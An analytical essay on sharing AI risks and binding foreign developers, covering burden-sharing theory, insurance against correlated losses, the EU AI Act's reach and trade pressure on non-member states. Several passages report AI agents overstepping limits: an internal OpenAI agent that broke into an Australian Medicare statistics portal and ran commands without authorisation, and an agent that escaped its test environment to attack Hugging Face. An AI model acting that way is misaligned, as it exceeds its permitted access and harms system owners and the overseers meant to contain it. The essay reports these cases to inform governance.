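How much partners owe each other in return depends on what they provide. Sangiovanni thinks that EU members owe each other less than fellow citizens do, because the EU supplies fewer goods and depends on its members to deliver them. He therefore favours insurance between states over equal incomes for all Europeans.

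The fund he supports would collect 0.35 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) from each member every year. A member would receive 0.5 per cent of its GDP for each percentage point by which unemployment exceeded its seven-year average. Greek unemployment in 2013 was 12 points above that average, so Greece would have received 6 per cent of GDP, or 5.65 per cent after its own contribution.

Sangiovanni compares this fund with the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs's proposal to pay every EU resident about €200 a month, which would cost 7.7 per cent of GDP. Between 2009 and 2016, the monthly payments would have brought Greece net transfers worth 3.35 per cent of its GDP, while the much cheaper fund would have brought it about 20 per cent. A bloc with limited money might likewise help its partners more by insuring them against large losses than by promising each of their citizens a small dividend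 from AI profits.

Most supporters of such a fund want states that draw more from it to pay more back later, so that no state gains over the long run. Sangiovanni instead wants richer members to subsidise poorer ones permanently. This goes beyond the bargains that shared uncertainty supports, in which riskier states pay more.

In AI, reciprocity applies first to supply chains such as the one Pax Silica covers. Under the partnership version, a supplier of chips or energy that stayed outside a safety bloc would still be responsible for a share of the costs of accidents and entitled to help when it was a victim.

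It is hard to say how much cooperation is enough. Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, accepts the principle of reciprocity but rejects Sangiovanni's view that full obligations of equality stop at the state's border. He argues that owning capital abroad and some kinds of trade between states also create these obligations. He points out that Sangiovanni requires only modest contributions from citizens, such as paying taxes and obeying the law, and that contributing slightly less does not reduce a citizen's claim. If such modest acts count, it is hard to see why making the chips on which a foreign industry depends would not.

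Sangiovanni's best answer is that his principle concerns the goods people need to form and pursue a plan for their lives, and only states can sustain the institutions that provide those goods. An AI supply chain does much less. His answer seems right for now, and it suggests that partners should share the costs arising from their joint activity without trying to equalise their wealth. If the threshold for contributing were much lower, writing on the public web might count as a contribution to the models trained on it. Almost every country would then be a partner, and the partnership version would no longer help a bloc decide whom to include.

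### The same models, the same failures

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a few states build frontier AI while many others mainly use systems built elsewhere. If ten governments ran their hospitals and tax offices on one model, a flaw in it could stop those services in all ten countries at once. A political decision can have a similar effect, as the US order against two of Anthropic's models did in June 2026.

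Insurance works badly under these conditions. Suppose n states pool their losses equally, so that each pays the average loss. Each state's loss has variance s², which measures its spread around its expected value, and any two states' losses have correlation r. The correlation is 0 if one state's loss doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if their losses rise and fall together.

The variance of the total loss contains n terms of s², one for each state, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², for the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss:

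s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but r stays the same, so adding members cannot remove the part of the risk that they all share. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the swings in the same units as the losses. The table gives the standard deviation of each member's share as a percentage of s, the figure for a state on its own.

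| Correlation (r) | 10 states | 20 states | Limit as membership grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 22% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 49% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 72% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 91% | 90% | 89% |

If losses are independent, ten states sharing their losses remove about two-thirds of the swings that each would face alone. If the correlation is 0.8, they remove only 9 per cent, and ten more members raise that to only 10 per cent. The true correlation for AI losses is unknown, but it probably varies with the kind of accident, from low for a single company's botched installation to high for a flaw in a model that everybody uses.

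A contribution from the developer helps much more than pooling among victims. If the developer paid half of every loss, the standard deviation for ten states with a correlation of 0.8 would fall from 91 to 45 per cent of s. The expected cost to each state would also halve, whereas pooling leaves it unchanged. But a failure large enough to hit ten countries might bankrupt the developer, so a compensation scheme would need to secure the money beforehand.

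States that rely on different models make better partners for the same reason. Suppose ten newcomers join the ten states whose losses have a correlation of 0.8, and the newcomers' losses are independent of one another and of everybody else's. The standard deviation of each share falls to 48 per cent of s, compared with 90 per cent if the newcomers used the same model as the original members. But the newcomers could reach 32 per cent by forming their own pool, so the original members would have to offer them lower contributions to persuade them to join.

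States with the same exposure can help each other prevent and contain failures. A hospital system that learns of a flaw from a neighbour can switch to its backup before the flaw does damage, and giving the warning takes the neighbour almost no effort. Testing takes more, so each state may leave it to the others. Blomquist and colleagues warn of this free riding because they treat AI safety as a public good, a benefit open to everyone. They also say that a state with enough resources and enough to lose may provide the good anyway. The home states of large developers are the most likely to do this, which gives a bloc of user states another reason to want them in the agreement.

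### Many hands in one supply chain

Polluter-pays reasoning is harder to apply when several parties contribute to a risk. A company might train a model in one state, using chips from a second and a data centre in a third, and a business in a fourth might adapt it and sell it to a hospital in a fifth. *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* discusses this as the "problem of many hands". In a loose network of contractors, no contractor can reasonably answer for the whole project, though each may be responsible for its own part.

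The Commission's 2006 principles start with the operator, meaning whoever controls the activity when the incident occurs. This simple rule works well for a smelter, but for AI the result depends on what counts as the activity. The operator is the developer if the activity is developing and supplying the model, but the hospital if the activity is running the model on a ward.

The choice also decides whether the harm counts as crossing a border. In the text that the Centre for International Law reproduces, damage is transboundary only if it occurs outside the state of origin. If the activity is running the model on a ward, the state of origin is the hospital's own country, and the principles do not cover patients injured there. A drafter who wants to cover foreign developers therefore has to define the activity as development and supply, or make the developer liable regardless of who was using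 the system.

If the developer has to pay first, victims also don't have to prove how much each company in the chain contributed to the harm. The developer could then recover money from a supplier or customer who was at fault. Blomquist and colleagues support this emphasis on the developer, warning that collective responsibility for AI safety must not weaken the accountability of leading developers and the states with the most power over them.

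### Open models

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can copy and run it. After that, the developer cannot control what users do. The person running the model in a harmful incident may be a criminal with no money, working in the same country as the victims.

A developer that releases an open model controls the decision to publish it, and its home state can regulate that decision. Polluter-pays reasoning therefore supports duties of care at release, but it is less convincing as a reason to charge the developer for every later harm. A user may have removed the model's safeguards, and if three similar models were available, each developer could say that the user could have done the same harm with another. A fixed contribution from all developers of sufficiently capable open models would avoid that dispute, although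 careful developers would then help pay for harm caused by careless ones.

A government that runs its own copy of an open model can keep using it after a foreign state orders the developer to cut off access. But everyone who runs a copy is exposed to any flaw in the original, and the developer cannot repair every copy remotely.

Charging for release could hurt poorer states that depend on free models. Blomquist and colleagues worry that safety requirements might hold back development and deepen inequalities. A bloc could reduce that danger by exempting less capable models, which would leave most everyday uses unaffected.

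### States that profit and victims that do not

Some states without a frontier developer still earn a great deal from AI, for example by hosting data centres, making components or holding shares in AI companies. Under the benefit principle, these states should help pay for harm, and Heaney's argument about capital ownership supports the same conclusion for shareholders. States that host data centres may also fall under the polluter-pays version, because part of the activity takes place on their territory.

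Charging beneficiaries is problematic because almost everyone benefits a little, and nobody can estimate future benefits well. A clinic in a poor country benefits from using an AI system to read X-rays, but it would be perverse to bill the clinic for an accident in a foreign laboratory. The principle is more useful when a bloc limits it to large, identifiable income, such as data-centre revenue or dividends from developers.

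Some victims neither built AI nor profited from it. A fishing nation that hardly uses AI could lose its port for a month because an AI agent attacked the port's ordinary computers. Under the partnership argument, it is owed nothing, because it gave the partners nothing to repay. The same is true of a state that would like to contribute but is too poor. The fishing nation cannot base a claim on shared exposure either, since it does not rely on the model that caused the damage. Polluter-pays reasoning does support its claim, just as a pedestrian hit by a car has a claim against the driver without owning a car.

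### Four outsiders

The arguments from common uncertainty and common origin often recommend different treatment for the same outsider.

| Outsider | Common uncertainty | Common origin |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Weak reason to insure it, because it knows more about its own risk than others do | Strong reason to impose duties and require payment |
| Its home state | Reason to include it in a deal on future gains if it might win, and in a loss pool if it might be harmed | Strong reason to make it regulate, give warnings and stand behind the developer |
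| State that only uses AI | Reason to include it in a loss pool, but not in a division of the prize | Reason to exchange warnings, and to charge it only for substantial AI income |
| State that does neither | Reason to include it in a loss pool if AI could still harm it | No reason to charge it, and a claim to compensation from the polluter |

The case for including a frontier developer rests almost entirely on common origin. The company may be as unsure as anyone about who will win the race, but it is a poor candidate for a loss pool because it knows things about its own tests and safeguards that others don't.

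The home state is the only one of the four that both arguments would include as a full participant. It may have a real chance at the prize, which the earlier example showed to be the condition for a self-interested deal on future gains, and it has legal authority over the source of the danger. Fairness also supports including it, because a government that has to answer for a laboratory can reasonably object to having no say in the rules. That supports a voice in decisions but not a veto, because a veto would let the government responsible for a risk block limits on that risk.

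A state that only uses AI has a good claim to protection because it faces the same uncertainty as the bloc's members. But if it depends on the same model as they do, admitting it will do little to stabilize the pool. The members might admit it for its own sake, or find it cheaper to include it in a warning network and seek compensation from the developer on its behalf.

A state that neither builds nor uses AI is a more useful member of a loss pool, because its losses are less likely to coincide with those of other members. But it may have little interest in joining if its own risk is low. Common uncertainty would justify charging it a small contribution in return for cover. Common origin, however, would entitle it to compensation without paying anything, so it could reasonably refuse to buy insurance against a danger that others created.

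## Binding developers based outside the bloc

A home state could regulate its developers, but it may not want to. The bloc then has to bind the company itself, but treaties normally bind only the states that join them. A company has to follow a treaty's terms only when a government with power over it turns them into law. For example, each party to the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime promises to make unauthorised access to computers a crime, and a hacker is then subject to that country's criminal law.

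The European Union can bind companies without separate national laws because its members have let its institutions make regulations that apply directly. The members of a looser bloc would each have to pass their own law, and developers would soon notice which law was weakest.

### Territory, effects and the market

Territory is the firmest basis for such a law, because a state can regulate the offices, staff and data centres on its soil, whoever owns them. This helps to explain why the Australian government wants AI companies to train models in Australia. It believes local training would give authorities more "access and influence", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

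States also claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has effects at home. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice let Turkey prosecute a French officer whose ship had sunk a Turkish one on the high seas. In 1945, an American court applied similar reasoning to business and held that US competition law covered foreign aluminium producers who had agreed abroad to limit their exports to the United States. Other governments resented this extension of US law for decades.

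Effects jurisdiction is hard to enforce. A state may make a rule about conduct abroad, but its police cannot search a foreign laboratory without the host government's consent, and courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines. If the developer has no staff or money in the bloc, a judgment against it may have very little effect.

A market-access condition avoids much of this problem by tying the duty to access the developer wants. The bloc can enforce the duty by stopping sales at home, without sending anyone abroad. The developer can also avoid the duty by staying out of the market, which makes the rule easier to defend against a complaint that the bloc is legislating for the whole world.

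### When the AI Act covers a foreign provider

The EU's AI Act uses all three bases but relies mostly on the market. Article 2 covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT) on the Union market, wherever the provider is established. This includes providers that supply a model for free, as long as they do so in the course of a commercial activity.

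Article 2 also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems, the products that companies build from models, if a system's output is used in the Union. If a recruitment agency in India ranked job applicants with an AI system and sent the ranking to a client in Paris, the Act could apply to the agency even if it sold no software in Europe.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists further duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". These providers must test their models for weaknesses and misuse, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack. The Act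 presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

These duties began on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a regulator has to know when a model was released to determine what its provider must do.

Under Article 54, a provider from outside the Union must also appoint a representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers the authorities on request. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

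The representative gives the Commission a point of contact, but the provider is liable for the fines for general-purpose models. A small law firm in Dublin could represent a developer worth hundreds of billions of euros without bringing any of the developer's money within the Commission's reach.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can require documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Under Article 93, it can then ask the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

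Article 101 caps fines at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports the same limit in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks its duties intentionally or negligently, ignores a request or gives a misleading answer, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a measure under Article 93.

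The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could pay up to €1.2 billion. A start-up with €20 million could in theory pay €15 million, three-quarters of its turnover, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

Whether a maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover is enough depends on how much a developer earns in the Union. Suppose it makes a fifth of its worldwide sales there and keeps 15 per cent of that as profit. Its yearly European profit is then 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, the same as the maximum fine. A company competing for a much larger prize might accept that. Losing access to the European market would cost it the same amount every year, and more as its European sales grew.

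### The first requests

The Commission sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers under the Act, so he has seen the process first-hand but also has a commercial interest in telling companies that they need a representative. He writes that the AI Office had been very cooperative until then, but now expected companies to have worked out whether the rules covered them, prepared their documents and appointed a representative in the Union.

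Reports differ on who received which questions. According to Mondaq, questions about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release went to an undisclosed group that included some of the most advanced developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries or taken part in informal talks. Arab48 describes more than 30 replies about safety and security, and includes Chinese companies among the recipients. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), which draws on the news agency AFP, gives a total of more than 30 for both subjects and adds that the Commission did not disclose the companies' names or home countries. If Mondaq's account, the most detailed of the three, is right, the number of developers that had to answer safety questions remains unknown.

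In July an agent running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' reports, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

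In mid-October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Arab48 points out that a request for information is neither a finding that a company broke the law nor a penalty. So the AI Act has shown that a bloc can make foreign developers answer questions, but not yet that it can force them to change or withdraw a leading model.

### An agent in an Australian health portal

Australia had no comparable law when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened day by day, using emails and messages later tabled in parliament.

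Someone had asked an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

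OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after finding it. It emailed an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. A duty on developers would not have prevented the part of the delay that occurred within the Australian government.

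OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Chief executive Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

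### What Australia could and could not require

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged at the hearing that telling the authorities had been voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Australian law already gave firms 72 hours to disclose an intrusion, but a similar duty for AI companies whose products break into someone else's system was only a possible reform, according to The Standard's *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). If a 72-hour limit had started on 12 August, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. It would still have learned nothing for the first eight weeks, because a reporting deadline starts when the company notices the incident. Shortening that period would have required a duty to monitor agents.

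Australia also could not demand to test the model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) quotes Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, as saying that the country had "no federal oversight of AI models". The government had been reviewing existing law one field at a time, including copyright, healthcare and medical-device software, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

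Australian criminal law could in principle apply, since the harm occurred on an Australian server. But unauthorised access offences usually require a person who meant to get in and knew they had no permission. A lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) explained why such offences fit AI agents poorly. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime, had not opened an investigation and saw no need for further action.

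Australia had informal leverage. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to be the main customers of large data centres awaiting government clearance, and both wanted looser copyright rules. That may help explain why a senior executive flew in to apologise. A poorer country with a smaller market might not have got a hearing.

On 10 November the government announced a market-access condition of its own. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by an Australian law firm, sets out the proposed duties for every frontier AI company that wishes to operate in the country. A company would have to:

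- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of its models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish a safety and security framework;
- adapt when the standards change.

The government plans a new regulator and "significant penalties", but it has not yet defined which models count as frontier AI, what "rapidly" means, or when the duties start. It expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. It has also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company could be guilty if its model caused harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm.

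### Relying on companies' promises

A bloc could instead ask developers to make voluntary commitments. These don't depend on jurisdiction, and companies can make them much faster than parliaments can legislate. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, which no single regulator could have required of all of them.

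OpenAI's conduct after the Medicare breach shows that a promise can have some effect. Kwon said the company now monitors training in real time and notifies those affected even before it fully understands an incident. It had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

But OpenAI had chosen that standard itself and could choose another. No outsider could check whether it had reported everything, and a company that made no promise would have no duty to report anything. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had been trying to find a standard for its "voluntary actions" and would support a legal duty to disclose. Companies rarely ask for such rules, and OpenAI's pending data-centre plans gave it a reason to sound agreeable. Kwon still had a point, because a company that decides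 alone when to disclose has a strong incentive to wait for more information.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. The code is a better model for a bloc than a pledge with no law behind it, because a company that refuses to sign still has the same duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

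### How market-access conditions fail

*Withdrawal.* A developer gains by leaving the bloc when compliance costs more than the profit it makes there. The developer in the earlier example would stay in the EU until compliance cost it 3 per cent of its turnover a year. If it made only 2 per cent of its sales in a smaller market, at the same margin, it would leave that market once compliance cost 0.3 per cent of its turnover. States therefore have more power if they set one condition together. A small state can also copy a larger market's rules, so that developers who already comply there have little extra to do.

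A developer's withdrawal from the bloc is easy to see, because its model is available elsewhere but not there. In 2024 Meta withheld its open multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from companies and individuals based in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. When a developer withdraws, the bloc loses the product and its leverage over the developer, while the model can still cause harm there from abroad.

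A developer may stay in the bloc's market but offer a later or more limited version there. Apple, for instance, held back its AI features from European iPhones until 2025, citing EU competition rules. A limited version may be safer for its users, but the regulator then examines that version while the more dangerous one runs elsewhere. Signs of this include different release dates, features or test scores for versions with the same name. These differences can be hard for outsiders to check. When journalists asked in September which versions of the models were available in the EU, the Commission declined to say. Requiring developers to declare every difference would help.

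*Harm from a system never sold in the bloc.* The agent that entered the Medicare portal was not a product, so a ban on sales would not have stopped it. The AI Act has a similar gap because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Arab48 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. That is plausible for a model that eventually goes on sale in Europe, but much less so for one that its developer only ever uses in-house abroad. Even if the Act applied, its definition of a serious incident centres on outcomes such as death, serious damage and major disruption of critical infrastructure, so reading a few program files might not qualify. Signs of this failure are incident reports or news stories about models that appear in no register.

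*Freely downloadable models.* An open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act. But a recall can remove only the official download, not the copies, and the developer may have no sales in the bloc to lose and no assets there to seize. Continued use of a model after its withdrawal would show that enforcement had failed. A regulator can still act against companies in the bloc that host the model or build it into products, but this puts the burden on local firms and leaves copies abroad untouched.

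*Retaliation by the home state.* A government may treat duties on its companies as an attack on itself. Washington has already denounced Australian plans to make technology companies responsible for user safety as "censorship", The Standard reports, and the Trump administration resents Australia's social media ban and its levies on platforms. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) also sets the breach in the context of tension with American technology companies. A home state may retaliate with tariffs, but it can also forbid its companies to comply. Britain gave its ministers that power in 1980, in response to American competition cases. A home state could also cut off the bloc's access to its models, as the US order against Anthropic did on security grounds.

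The Commission has kept enforcing its other digital laws despite pressure. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment. A single mid-sized state would find it harder to resist, so members have another reason to agree in advance to keep the rule if one of them comes under pressure.

### What a drafter has to settle

The most important drafting choice is what triggers a duty. A duty triggered by the sale of a particular model does not cover models used only internally, so it makes sense to attach some duties to the company. A workable clause might require any developer that offers an AI product in the bloc to report unauthorised access by any of its models, released or not, to a computer in a member state within 72 hours of discovering it. Testing duties could still apply only to models that the developer sells or is preparing to sell. For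 a developer that sells nothing in the bloc, the bloc has to rely on effects jurisdiction and the cooperation of the developer's home state.

A local representative should have the authority to obtain documents and the technical knowledge to explain an incident. If the bloc also wants to collect fines, it has to require financial security or assets within its territory, since appointing a representative provides neither. Governments need a single incident desk, staffed day and night, for the representative to contact. Such a desk would have saved Australia several of the days it lost after OpenAI's email.

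Each member, a common body or private evaluators could carry out inspections. Separate inspections by every member would multiply the cost and the number of people with access to sensitive systems. A lead inspector whose results all members accept would be better, if the members trust it. If the developer or its home state refuses to let a model leave the country, the agreement should allow inspectors to test it on the developer's premises. Inspectors will also need to see internal models, or they will miss systems like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

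The agreement should include sanctions between a warning letter and a full withdrawal of the model. If hospitals across the bloc depend on a model, withdrawing it suddenly could do more damage than the original breach, and the developer will know that. The penalty for a late report could be a fine. A developer that refuses inspection could be barred from launching new models or taking new customers while its existing services continue. The agreement should also say who decides on a full withdrawal, and how quickly, because members that depend heavily on the developer will be tempted to delay.

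## Trade and other pressure on non-member states

If a developer sells nothing in the bloc, the members have to influence its home state, and they cannot do that by writing duties into their own treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which governs how states make and apply treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party state without its consent. Under Article 35, a non-party takes on an obligation only if the parties intend this and the non-party accepts in writing. For rights, Article 36 presumes that a non-party consents until it indicates otherwise.

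A bloc could therefore promise a non-member state warnings or compensation without that state's signature, but it could not oblige the state to license its laboratories. It can, however, make staying outside less attractive. Its members may refuse to buy from the non-member state, sell to it or invest in it, unless another treaty, such as a trade agreement, forbids them to. International lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act of this kind retorsion.

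*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identifies making participation worthwhile as one of the open problems for a body that would set AI standards. Governments faced a version of this problem in the 1980s, when they negotiated the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

### The ozone treaty's trade article

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy ozone, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. If only some states had accepted the limits, factories could have moved to the others. Article 4, which later amendments extended, discouraged this by restricting trade with non-parties. The parties banned imports of the first group of chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. They then banned imports of listed products containing the chemicals, including refrigerators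 and car air conditioners. They also agreed to give no new subsidies, credits or insurance for exports of equipment that would help a non-party make the chemicals.

The parties had to consider a further ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they concluded that this ban was not feasible. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they cannot tell from a circuit board how the factory cleaned it.

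Article 4 also lets the parties trade normally with a non-party if their joint meeting determines that it fully complies with the limits and with Article 4 itself, and if it has submitted data to prove this. To qualify, a non-party must therefore restrict its own trade with states that don't comply. Because the trade restrictions depend on a state's conduct and not on whether it has joined the treaty, the parties can defend them as a way of protecting the ozone layer. A government that cannot get the treaty through its parliament can still avoid the restrictions by meeting these conditions.

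Every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009. Its restrictions on trade with non-members were not the only reason, because the treaty also gave poorer countries extra time to comply and, from 1990, money. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes for the restricted chemicals, so no country had to do without refrigerators. A government that wants the power of the most powerful AI systems for itself would have no such substitute if it accepted a limit on them.

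### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus examined a simpler penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his hypothetical club each charge at least a target price for every tonne of carbon dioxide emitted on their territory. They also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon dioxide was emitted in making them, so officials do not have to trace those emissions.

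Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions, each of which joined only if membership left it better off. Without a tariff, no region joined. At target carbon prices of $12.50 and $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 per cent brought in all or nearly all of them. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5 per cent. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff, the highest he tried, did not sustain a large club.

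These results assume that non-members do not retaliate, and Nordhaus proposed changing trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. The penalty also costs members unusually little, because a small tariff can improve their terms of trade. An embargo on advanced chips lacks this advantage, since the seller loses the sale. But the failure at $100 is the result most relevant to AI. A penalty that persuades states to accept a rule requiring a small sacrifice may be useless when the sacrifice is larger, and giving up the lead in AI could be a very large one.

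### When a state joins

A state that considers only its own gains and losses will join a bloc if

B + S ≥ C

where B is the value of the benefits reserved for members, S is the loss that sanctions would cause it as an outsider, and C is the cost of following the rules. The general safety that the bloc provides does not appear, because a free rider enjoys it too. If a state's own developers endanger its own people, restraining them is partly a benefit, which lowers C.

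The numbers in this example are invented, and the amounts are in billions of dollars a year. The loss from sanctions rises in proportion to the bloc's share of the world market. The bloc's founders have 20 per cent of that market, and ten identical small states together have 5 per cent.

| Outsider | Share of world market | C | B | S for each 10% of the market in the bloc | Joins when the bloc has |
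|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each small state | 0.5% | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Mid-sized economy | 10% | 30 | 5 | 10 | 25% |
| Large economy | 15% | 55 | 10 | 15 | 30% |
| Worried frontier power | 25% | 150 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Determined frontier power | 25% | 400 | 25 | 25 | 150% |

When the bloc contains only the founders, S and B are each 1 for a small state, which together just cover the cost of 2. The ten small states join and take the bloc to 25 per cent. That is enough to bring in the mid-sized economy, which takes the bloc to 35 per cent. The large economy then joins, and the bloc has half the market, which brings in the worried frontier power too. Each entry has raised the pressure on those still outside. If the founders had started with 15 per cent, nobody would have joined.

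The determined frontier power stays out. Even with every other state in the bloc, it would lose 187.5 from sanctions and 25 in missed benefits, far less than the 400 it would give up by joining. The two frontier powers differ only in how much their governments think they would lose through restraint. The worried power believes its own laboratories might cause a disaster, so it has less to lose by slowing them down. To bring in the determined power by sanctions alone, the bloc would have to double the damage they do.

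The same process can run backwards. If a founder with 10 per cent of the market left, the worried frontier power would face only 40 per cent and would leave as well. The large economy would then face 25 per cent, less than the 30 per cent needed to keep it in, and would also leave. The mid-sized economy and the small states would follow, leaving only the other founders.

The example has so far assumed that sanctions do no harm to the states that impose them. With 75 per cent of the market in the bloc, the large economy is 45 better off inside than outside, so it could lose up to 45 in trade with the holdout and still want to stay. The worried frontier power only just broke even when it joined, so any loss would make it leave. If the holdout also retaliated, and did as much damage for its size as the bloc's sanctions do, the worried power would lose 62.5 and leave, and the others would again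 follow. A drafter should therefore look for members that gain clearly from staying, and be wary of relying on a powerful state that joined reluctantly.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Trade pressure of this kind is central to the plan for an International AI Organization in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). The organization would certify states, and each state would supervise its own companies. The plan borrows from the international bodies for aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

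To be certified, a state would have to put the international standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. The standards might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, companies that train with large amounts of computing power, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company or project, so a developer could not escape the rules by renting chips in another certified state.

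Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips, models and other inputs to those jurisdictions. Members of existing export-control groups exchange information about sensitive sales and agree not to undercut a member that refuses a buyer. Trager and colleagues suggest that AI exporters do the same.

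The plan leaves out AI built under a state's direct authority for its armed forces or intelligence services. It does not need an exemption like the one in the Montreal Protocol, because the certificate already depends on a state's conduct. The incentive to conform would come from trade, so the organisation could certify a state without treaty powers over it. A certificate would not guarantee access to chips, because exporters could still refuse a sale for other reasons, so a government has less reason to pass unpopular laws if the US government may withhold the chips anyway.

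Each participating state would enforce the trade restrictions through its own law. Trager and colleagues also propose a stronger version, in which a state must impose the restrictions, after some lead time, to keep its own certificate. States usually hope that others will bear the cost of sanctions, but under this rule a state that quietly kept trading with an uncertified partner would risk its access to every certified market. Governments that wanted to stop enforcing would have to get the rules changed. Trager and colleagues say the international shipping regime has used such requirements successfully, but warn that the departure of one key market could set off a series of exits or reduce the scheme to its weaker version.

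Public listing can hurt a country even when the listing body has no power to punish it. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that being on the Financial Action Task Force's "grey list" reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. This is encouraging for certification, but banks already check where money comes from, and importers have no comparable way to check where AI has been used.

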